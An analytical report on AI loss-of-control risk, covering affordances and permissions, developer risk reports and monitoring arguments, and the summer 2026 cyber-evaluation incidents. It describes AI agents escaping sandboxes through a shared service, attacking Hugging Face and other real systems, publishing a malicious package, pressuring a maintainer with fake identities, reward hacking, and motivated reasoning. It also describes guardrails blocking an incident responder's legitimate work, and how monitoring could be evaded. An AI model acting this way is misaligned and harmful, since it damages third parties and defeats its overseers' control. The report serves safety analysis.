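In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide a system's surroundings more finely. They want to prevent situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Because the role of a model's capabilities and inclinations is still poorly understood, they concentrate on three external factors: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

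Suppose a group of hospitals uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its payroll software.

The deployment context is the agent's intended use and the environment it works in. The same agent with the same tools could do much less damage if it were fixing bugs in a card game. Stix and colleagues would have the hospitals ask whether the context is high-stakes, as it is in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. Even a failure in payroll could affect the patients' medication records if the two systems share a login server.

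The affordances include a command line, a copy of the source code, an internet connection for downloading software libraries, and an access token for the service that stores the code. Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs each one, then considering every action it could enable. The second step is hard because a command line is largely a means of finding further affordances. If a programmer once left the database password in a configuration file, the agent can reach the database, even though nobody listed it. An internet connection that downloads libraries can usually upload files too.

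Permissions are the agent's authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. For example, it may be allowed to edit its own copy of the code but not to merge the changes into the live version. Stix and colleagues recommend the established security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires.

Whether the agent has an opportunity to merge depends on how the hospitals impose the restriction. They could give it a token that only allows reading, so that the storage service rejects any attempt to merge. The agent then has no opportunity to merge unless it can find another token that allows it. If they instead give it a token that allows merging and write "do not merge" in its instructions, it has the opportunity, and the hospitals are relying on it to obey. A document that lists the agent's permissions could describe both arrangements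 in the same words.

Human approval falls between the two. If an engineer must approve each change, the agent can't merge by itself, but this barrier depends on the engineer's attention, which may be poor by the fortieth request of the day. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances or permissions.

They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI systems into higher-stakes settings with broader affordances. Eventually, they think, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Their best argument for working on opportunity directly is that even a complete solution to misalignment would not prevent those malfunctions. However,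 restricting an agent's affordances usually makes it less useful, which is why there is pressure to broaden them.

### Intended, actual and believed affordances

The hospitals may think they have given the agent access to a single website that hosts software libraries. Because of a mistake in the firewall settings, it can reach the whole internet. Meanwhile, its instructions, which somebody wrote for an earlier version, describe it as offline. The intended affordance is one website, the actual affordance is the internet, and the believed affordance, if the model takes its instructions at face value, is no connection at all. ("Believed" carries no more weight here than "trying" did earlier. It means that the model's output is best explained by its treating the connection as absent.)

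Whether a model makes an attempt depends largely on the affordances it believes it has, and whether the attempt succeeds depends on those it actually has. Safety documents tend to describe the affordances the developer intended, because those are the ones the developer knows about. Anthropic's list of protections against biological misuse had the same weakness while the contractors' filters were off, because it described the intended protections rather than the actual ones.

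An actual affordance that the model doesn't believe exists is hidden, in Gaver's sense. It is harmless only until the model notices it, which a capable model exploring a file system may do at any time. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 simulated office jobs, with 25 runs of each. Every scenario contained a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity for misconduct, but the agents had to discover both from emails and documents and could miss them. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored separately whether each agent's written reasoning showed awareness of the opportunity. Without this score, an agent that overlooked the opportunity would look the same as one that saw it and declined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever misbehaved, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most.

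The tools in that test were simulated, so the agents' affordances were false and nothing they did could hurt a real company. Much safety testing relies on this arrangement, which works only if the model takes the simulated tools for real ones.

Underestimating what a model can access is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the incidents covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Somebody had to test the connection to find the error, because the instructions matched the intended design.

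### When the only output is text

If the coding agent had only a chat window, without its command line, network or token, it could still affect the world through the people who read its output. If an engineer pastes its code into the payroll system without checking it, the system changes just as it would have if the agent had merged the code itself. The agent needs the engineer's cooperation, which it may get simply because its last hundred suggestions were fine.

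The safecracker in the locked room has the same channel, because they can still lie to a caller. The model in Shah and colleagues' example also needs only this channel to knowingly give wrong answers.

How much such a model could do depends on who reads its output and how far they trust it. A student who gets a false answer about the Thirty Years War loses a mark, but a minister's adviser who relies on a slanted briefing could affect a whole country. The reader may also be another program. Developers use models to write training data for later models, so text that no human examines closely might still influence how those models behave. A model could also use text to get the affordances it lacks, by recruiting people or by persuading its users that it needs wider access.

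Being limited to text still restricts a model, because it has to act through people, who are slow, sometimes refuse, and may remember afterwards what it suggested. It can't copy its own weights to another computer in the few seconds before anybody looks. But the most important fact about its opportunity is what people do with the text, and the claim that a model "can only produce text" leaves that out.

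### A model inside the company that built it

Anthropic's reports on misalignment are mostly about models that have a great deal to act on. In Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026*, the threat is a model with "powerful affordances within an organization" that uses them, of its own accord, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The organisation might be an AI developer or a government, and the model might, for instance, alter the results of safety research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, uses the same threat model.

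The harm Anthropic has in mind is indirect and very large, something like an increase of half or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. It considers this very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and humans review and revise whatever they produce. It considers the threat highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight, though this depends on whether the models have dangerous goals and how well the company monitors them. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 fell between these cases. Anthropic used it for research, training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes without a human operator, but it was reliable only at relatively simple tasks.

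Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm, which fall naturally into pairs. Each pair requires the model to have something different to act on:

| Pathways | What the model would need |
|---|---|
| Holding back on safety research in general; undermining particular projects | Research tasks, and people who rely on the results |
| Planting backdoors in code to help later models; poisoning their training data | The ability to change code or data in ways that survive review |
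| Copying its weights out and operating independently; running unnoticed inside the company | Access to the weights and a route out; computing power and credentials |
| Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments | Outside organisations that trust its work |

A company can therefore block one pathway and leave another open. Cutting off a model's internet access makes it much harder for the model to copy itself out, but does almost nothing to stop it from doing deliberately mediocre safety research, which might work as long as the person reading the research trusts it.

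In February, Anthropic's threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August, as thezvi notes, it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. thezvi thinks this leaves out too much, since a model can do serious damage incidentally while pursuing another goal. The change also makes the two reports' ratings slightly harder to compare.

### The argument from monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* breaks the risk down into three sources: misalignment the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The total is

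$$R = \sum_i p_i\,h_i\,u_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that misalignment of type $i$ occurs, $h_i$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $u_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi calls this an accounting identity, which is fair. It is true by definition, so everything depends on the estimates. The first two factors mostly concern the model's motives and means, while $u_i$ is where its opportunity comes in.

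Anthropic argues in four steps that $u_i$ is small for harm that staff could reverse. A model that wanted to cause a catastrophe from inside the company would probably have to make many attempts. Many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitoring would probably catch at least one. Staff could then probably prevent the worst of the harm.

This is attractive because even fairly poor monitoring seems to be enough to catch at least one of many independent attempts. If a fraction $m$ of attempts are monitored, and the monitors catch a fraction $d$ of those, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all go unnoticed is $(1-md)^n$. With invented values of $m = 0.8$ and $d = 0.5$, a single attempt has a 60% chance of going unnoticed, but ten attempts have only about a 0.6% chance of all going unnoticed.

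This conclusion depends mainly on the assumption of independence. If there is a 10% chance that the monitors can't recognise this kind of sabotage at all, then the chance of going unnoticed is at least 10%, however many attempts the model makes. The same problem arises if the model can tell where the monitors are running and acts only elsewhere.

So the argument depends heavily on another of Anthropic's claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Part of the evidence is that models are poor at complicated reasoning they don't write down. As thezvi reports, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A claim about what the model can do undetected therefore depends on a claim about its skill.

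thezvi has two further objections. One is that Anthropic ran a cybersecurity evaluation about 141,000 times with unintended internet access, and noticed three intrusions into real systems only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. The other is that a dangerous attempt might resemble the minor misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate, so catching one might not cause any alarm. The second seems more serious to me, because better coverage wouldn't fix it.

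Timing also limits the argument. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning software reviews logs after the model has acted. This reduces the model's opportunity to carry on undetected, but not its opportunity to act once. Sandboxes, blocking classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes can stop an action beforehand. The difference matters most for irreversible harm, which Anthropic treats separately. The main worries there are that a model will copy its weights out or keep itself running inside the company. Catching later attempts helps little if the first has already sent out the weights. thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing this, or limit the harm afterwards.

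### Inside and outside the company

Anthropic argues separately that customers' use of its models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own internal use, partly because it expects other organisations to use them less heavily and more cautiously. But it calls external harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", whereas it calls most of the internal harm "likely" to be. The lower confidence makes sense because customers choose what to connect a model to, and Anthropic acknowledged in February that it knows less about how they use it. Its argument about external use depends mainly on assuming that customers give models less to act on.

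For malicious users, the order is roughly reversed, since the public is the main concern and employees are a much smaller group. The August report covers Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, which thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use. Withholding it from the public removes nearly every outsider's opportunity to misuse it, unless somebody steals the weights. Withholding it doesn't reduce the model's own opportunity, because the powerful affordances are in the company's internal systems.

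### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began publishing these assessments fairly recently. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". At that point, the company's scaling policy had come into force mainly to address misuse by humans. The February rating was "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. The August rating of "low" was intended.

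Taken at face value, the August argument still supports a rating of "very low". According to thezvi, Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of the argument. This fits Anthropic's explanation that models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations prompted the change. thezvi agrees with the decision and adds that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low" anyway, so the overall rating could hardly have been lower.

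In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

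If the risk is rated low because models aren't yet skilled enough, the reassurance comes from their lack of means, and it will weaken as they improve, even if Anthropic changes nothing else. Such a rating doesn't show that the model has no opportunity.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

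### Four companies in early 2026

METR had more information for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR also drew on its own tests of public models and on a red-team exercise inside Anthropic.

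METR defines a rogue deployment as a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but concluded that they lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR did not report that any such deployment had taken place. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that agents inside these companies had no opportunity for anything serious. As in the October review, a lack of skill held them back.

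METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The spring result is therefore a poor guide to the models companies use now. As for means, METR noted in a June progress report that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take humans weeks.

The companies could influence the public report, though they could not veto it. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of non-public information. They could also redact that information, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided comparing companies, but it stands by its conclusions. These arrangements seem more likely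 to have kept problems out of the report than to have added false ones. They therefore give little reason to doubt the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, but more reason to be careful about the reassuring finding that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust.

### What models do with a hole in the sandbox

Developers can learn about a model's behaviour by deliberately giving it an opportunity to misbehave. In a hypothetical example, a developer weakens a sandbox so that models inside it can reach credentials and files outside, then tests two models. The older model uses the credentials or files in 40% of scenarios, and the newer one in 4%.

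The testers made the hole themselves, so both models had an opening in every scenario. The results differed in whether the model found the hole and used it, which depends on its skill and its inclinations. They therefore don't show that the newer model is better contained, and they don't measure how many holes there are in the sandboxes the developer uses for real work.

Both quantities matter. Suppose the developer runs an agent a million times, and one sandbox in a thousand has a comparable hole. If the agents behaved as they did in the test, the older model would go through about 400 of the thousand holes and the newer one through about 40. The developer could get the same improvement by keeping the older model and repairing nine in ten holes. A developer that had only replaced the model could not cite that as evidence that it had repaired the holes, or vice versa.

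The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in real work as in tests, which may be false if the model can tell them apart. Fixing a vulnerability doesn't depend on this assumption, because the vulnerability stays fixed whether or not the model thinks anyone is watching.

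## The cyber evaluation incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that models under test had attacked real computer systems. The models did so through openings that the testers either did not know about or had not thought dangerous, whereas testers who weaken a sandbox on purpose know where the opening is.

All three were measuring how well models can hack. In a typical test, a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a piece of secret text called a flag. The testers want to know the most a model can do, so they switch off the filters that normally stop customers from using it to attack computers. Only the developers' staff and trusted evaluators ran the models in these tests, and none of them wanted to attack anyone, so any opportunity to do harm belonged to the models.

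### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use, with safeguards on. Others used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff worked with. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

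OpenAI believed the sandboxes kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal service that supplied it. The agents used this service as a message board, and from 8 July they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of other companies.

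Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. SC Media reported that Hugging Face's own triage system, which uses a language model, detected it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged separate activity by the agents inside its own research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials the next day and realised that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

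OpenAI had earlier reasons to doubt the sandbox. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the software service, investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The repairs covered only the flaws OpenAI knew of, and because agents had just broken the previous version, it had fairly good reason to expect others.

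In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on the research model. The agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. If OpenAI had tested whether a single agent could get out of the sandbox, it might well have underestimated the opportunity, because the other agents were part of each agent's circumstances.

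A weakness of these findings is that the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught any.

Restrictions on users then hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with commercial models, which meant sending them large volumes of real attack commands. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company complains that the providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attacking agents faced no such filters. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. Schemes for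 vetted access, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, could make such blocks less common, but only for companies that apply before they need access.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports the results of the review that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. In six of the roughly 141,000 runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude was told in its prompts that its simulation had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, both believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open.

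Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

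PyPI's automated defences removed the package, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the attacks at the time, nor did the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July. Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July by searching old transcripts, but missed a fourth from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic discovered that one in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, then scanned about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing else as serious. About six months had passed between the earliest known attack and the discovery that some of the tests were online.

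OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, so their opportunity depended on their skill. Claude faced no barrier and used only basic techniques against its victims, so even an excellent study of whether it could escape a sealed sandbox would have missed the problem.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its models internet access. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks and wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers 122 runs. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

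In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it concedes that several attempts came close and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The team noticed the traffic through general security monitoring, since AISI had nothing designed to watch the tests as they ran.

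AISI knew about the connection but mistakenly expected the models to use it only for the task. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI correctly stresses that no model escaped from its sandbox, but the sandbox protected only AISI's other systems. It did not protect the maintainer, whom the models could reach through the connection AISI had opened.

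| Tests | Who had access | Limit the testers assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A small number of its own staff, for the research model | Agents could not reach the internet or one another | A shared software service let them do both |
| Anthropic | Anthropic and its evaluation partner | The test environment had no internet connection | The connection was open |
| AISI | AISI's evaluators | Models would use the internet only to get tools | Some used it to target real people and projects |

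The limits on people held in all three cases, and only the limits on the models failed. Keeping the research model from the public didn't protect Hugging Face, because the model got there without a member of the public directing it.

### What the models were after

Having the opportunity to attack a stranger doesn't explain why a model would do it. In 112 of the 122 runs at AISI, models with the same kind of internet access stayed within bounds. So we can also learn something from the incidents about motive, meaning only whatever best explains the models' output, but claims about motive need separate evidence.

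OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to reward hacking, earning a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more, and sometimes received a reward for it.

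According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

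The agents knew that the attack was outside the task. One acknowledged this in its written reasoning, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it". A few considered telling a human, but none did. They did respect some rules. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied, but the intrusion into Hugging Face continued. At AISI, Mythos 5 deceived people when it had a similar chance.

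Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed between July and September, though the facts about the open connection did not. In July, it regarded them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, since Claude had been attacking what it apparently took for a simulation. Its later assessment finds two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm. (Anthropic had called the first of these "motivated reasoning" in August.)

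The evidence comes partly from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted each model from a point in its transcript, sometimes after changing what the model had seen, and observed what it did next. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to judge that the internet was real. This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, although it doesn't settle what the model "believed" at any given moment.

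The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself, which looked encouraging in July, but it usually carried on when Anthropic resampled it.

AISI is more cautious and cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world. Faulty prompts sometimes led agents to conclude that the task had no solution within its intended scope, but some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from one long sequence by a single agent, so comparing 17 with two is a poor way to rank the models' inclinations.

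Investigators did not find a model pursuing a grand plan of its own in any of these incidents. The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score, and Claude was trying to capture a flag. The intrusion at Hugging Face would still have happened even if a developer had been right that its models had no goal of seizing power.

### The missing safeguards

One might object that the incidents may reveal little about AI systems in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' models have. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround models in Codex, its coding product, could cut the rate at which models compromised outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate with simpler research prompts. A second model that reviews risky actions before they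 run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript that OpenAI tested.

Anthropic's test results were also fairly favourable. The cyber classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July, and the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated.

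The objection is reasonable as a claim about customers. We can't infer from these incidents how often GPT-5.6 Sol breaks into other companies' servers while fixing a customer's website. The models still had their ordinary safety training, but they were doing unusual work for a long time with the filters off.

It doesn't work as a defence of the tests themselves, because the victims' systems were real. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often run without production safeguards. Its research model was never going into production, so guardrails there would have protected nobody from it. Models also run without such safeguards outside tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company's partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards.

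Relying on filters meant for malicious users has a further problem. Models have to write attacks in ExploitGym, and OpenAI reports that its safeguards would have flagged their high-risk answers as unsafe. But if a filter flags the assigned hacking as well as the unauthorised hacking, the test can't run with the filter on, and an alarm doesn't show that an agent has left the sandbox. The Codex instructions and the reviewer of risky actions look more relevant, since they address the agent's own conduct and a developer could use them in research. But OpenAI tested them after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how well its safeguards work. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when tens of thousands of agents run at once, though with far fewer willing participants they might never have organised an attack.

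### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model. It is cutting high-risk tests off from the internet, including indirect routes through shared services, and adding separate layers of isolation around the tests. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning from internal coding to research, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

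Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks an agent's action if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. It now asks outside evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox has no internet connection, unless the test needs one, and to check that every task is solvable. Prompts should include the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than the claim "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and might lead the model to conclude that the websites it finds are simulated.

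AISI will grant internet access only when there is a positive reason to, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Like Anthropic, it will check that tasks have a legitimate solution. That check addresses motive, because impossible tasks seem to push models towards cheating, while the network controls address opportunity.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer models would behave better. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were correct this time, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

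## Why the two limits need different evidence

If a developer wants to claim both that malicious people can't use its model for serious harm and that the model can't do serious harm by itself, it has to decide which tests support which claim. Delaney and colleagues' guide to internal risk reports, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both give fairly detailed answers. The framework is OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each document lists the evidence for the two claims separately, and the lists overlap surprisingly little given that they concern the same model.

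### What the lists contain

Delaney and colleagues ask developers for the following evidence about models and insiders:

| | A model acting by itself | An insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on advanced benchmarks; skill at AI research and programming; ability to reason covertly | How much the model adds to what public models offer; tests of dangerous skills; resistance to jailbreaks |
| Motive | Honeypot tests; cases of reward hacking; studies of the model's internal workings; logs of misbehaviour | Background checks; security violations; numbers of staff flagged as a concern |
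| Opportunity | Uses and permissions; monitoring; security tests; control evaluations | Numbers of staff with each kind of access; logging; barriers to unauthorised use; defences against social engineering |

A honeypot test gives a model an apparently unwatched chance to act against its developer. In a control evaluation, a model tries to get past all the developer's protections at once.

The details under opportunity differ more than the table suggests. For the model, Delaney and colleagues ask whether it can run commands, how much of its code goes into live systems without human review, and whether it can widen its own access. For insiders, they ask how many people can use, fine-tune or copy each model, including retired models that are still highly capable, and how many can use versions with weaker filters. A staff count is almost useless for judging the model's opportunity, because one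 employee could give an agent administrator rights.

Delaney and colleagues also want developers to compare internal models with public ones, and to show that internal use doesn't add meaningfully to the existing risk. This makes sense for insiders, who could use a public model instead and would gain little from the advice of an internal model that is barely more capable. But an agent running on that internal model could still edit the company's training code if it had access, which a public chatbot can't do. The guide does count wider access as part of the added risk, so a developer that follows it has to compare what the two models are connected to as well as their test scores.

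Appendix C of OpenAI's framework covers malicious users in general. A developer can argue that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. The suggested tests measure how much red-teamers achieve with given resources, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can create without anyone noticing.

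For misalignment, OpenAI lists five possible claims. The model may be unable to carry out the harm autonomously, may have good values, or may reliably follow instructions that rule the harm out. Human and AI overseers may catch it in time, or the system may give it no channel to act through. The last claim depends on limits on internet access, credentials, files and what the model can retain between sessions. Besides ordinary red-teaming of these limits, OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", which test whether the model can get past deliberately weakened security controls. If it can't, the full-strength controls presumably have some margin.

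The safeguards a model needs depend on what it is good at. Under the framework's main table, models with High biological or chemical capability need safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Models with High cybersecurity capability also need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that is good at hacking might disable the sandboxing and monitoring that OpenAI relies on.

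### Whether the 2025 framework still applies

OpenAI has added to the Preparedness Framework but apparently not replaced it. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework and called for a broader approach. But in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI still assesses models under the framework's categories.

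Appendix C has nevertheless fallen behind in one respect. Its tables illustrate safeguards for models with High capability, and OpenAI now releases models above that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, that model was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, put both GPT-6.2 models at that level too. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, whose web address begins with "thezvi".)

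The 2025 framework lists no safeguards for Critical models and says only that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified some. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It began introducing stricter isolation, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights and more monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The lists in Appendix C are therefore best read as a guide to which kind of evidence goes with which claim, not as a description of OpenAI's current practice.

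OpenAI still separates the two risks. Its latest system card, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, lists malicious misuse by people and misaligned behaviour by models as separate reasons for strengthening its security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same week, arranges safeguards by stage: sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for models in external use.

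### An invented example

With some invented numbers, it is easy to see how good evidence about users can leave the model's opportunity untouched.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious attack. Of these, 5% get past the safeguards, and 2% of those who get past them succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1$$

The developer then introduces vetting that excludes 99% of the attackers. Ten remain, and if their chances are the same as before, the expected number falls to 0.01.

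Suppose also that the model runs a million times a year, with a one-in-a-million chance in each run of attempting something seriously harmful of its own accord. In 10% of runs, it has adequate affordances, so that an attempt would succeed. In the other 90%, an attempt would fail. The expected number of successes is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

Now the developer restricts the model to trusted staff, who run it only 100,000 times a year. But they use it on the company's own code and servers, so it has adequate affordances in every run. The expected number is still 0.1, because the model had adequate affordances in 100,000 runs a year before the restriction too. The staff's good intentions don't lower this number, because nobody intended the harm.

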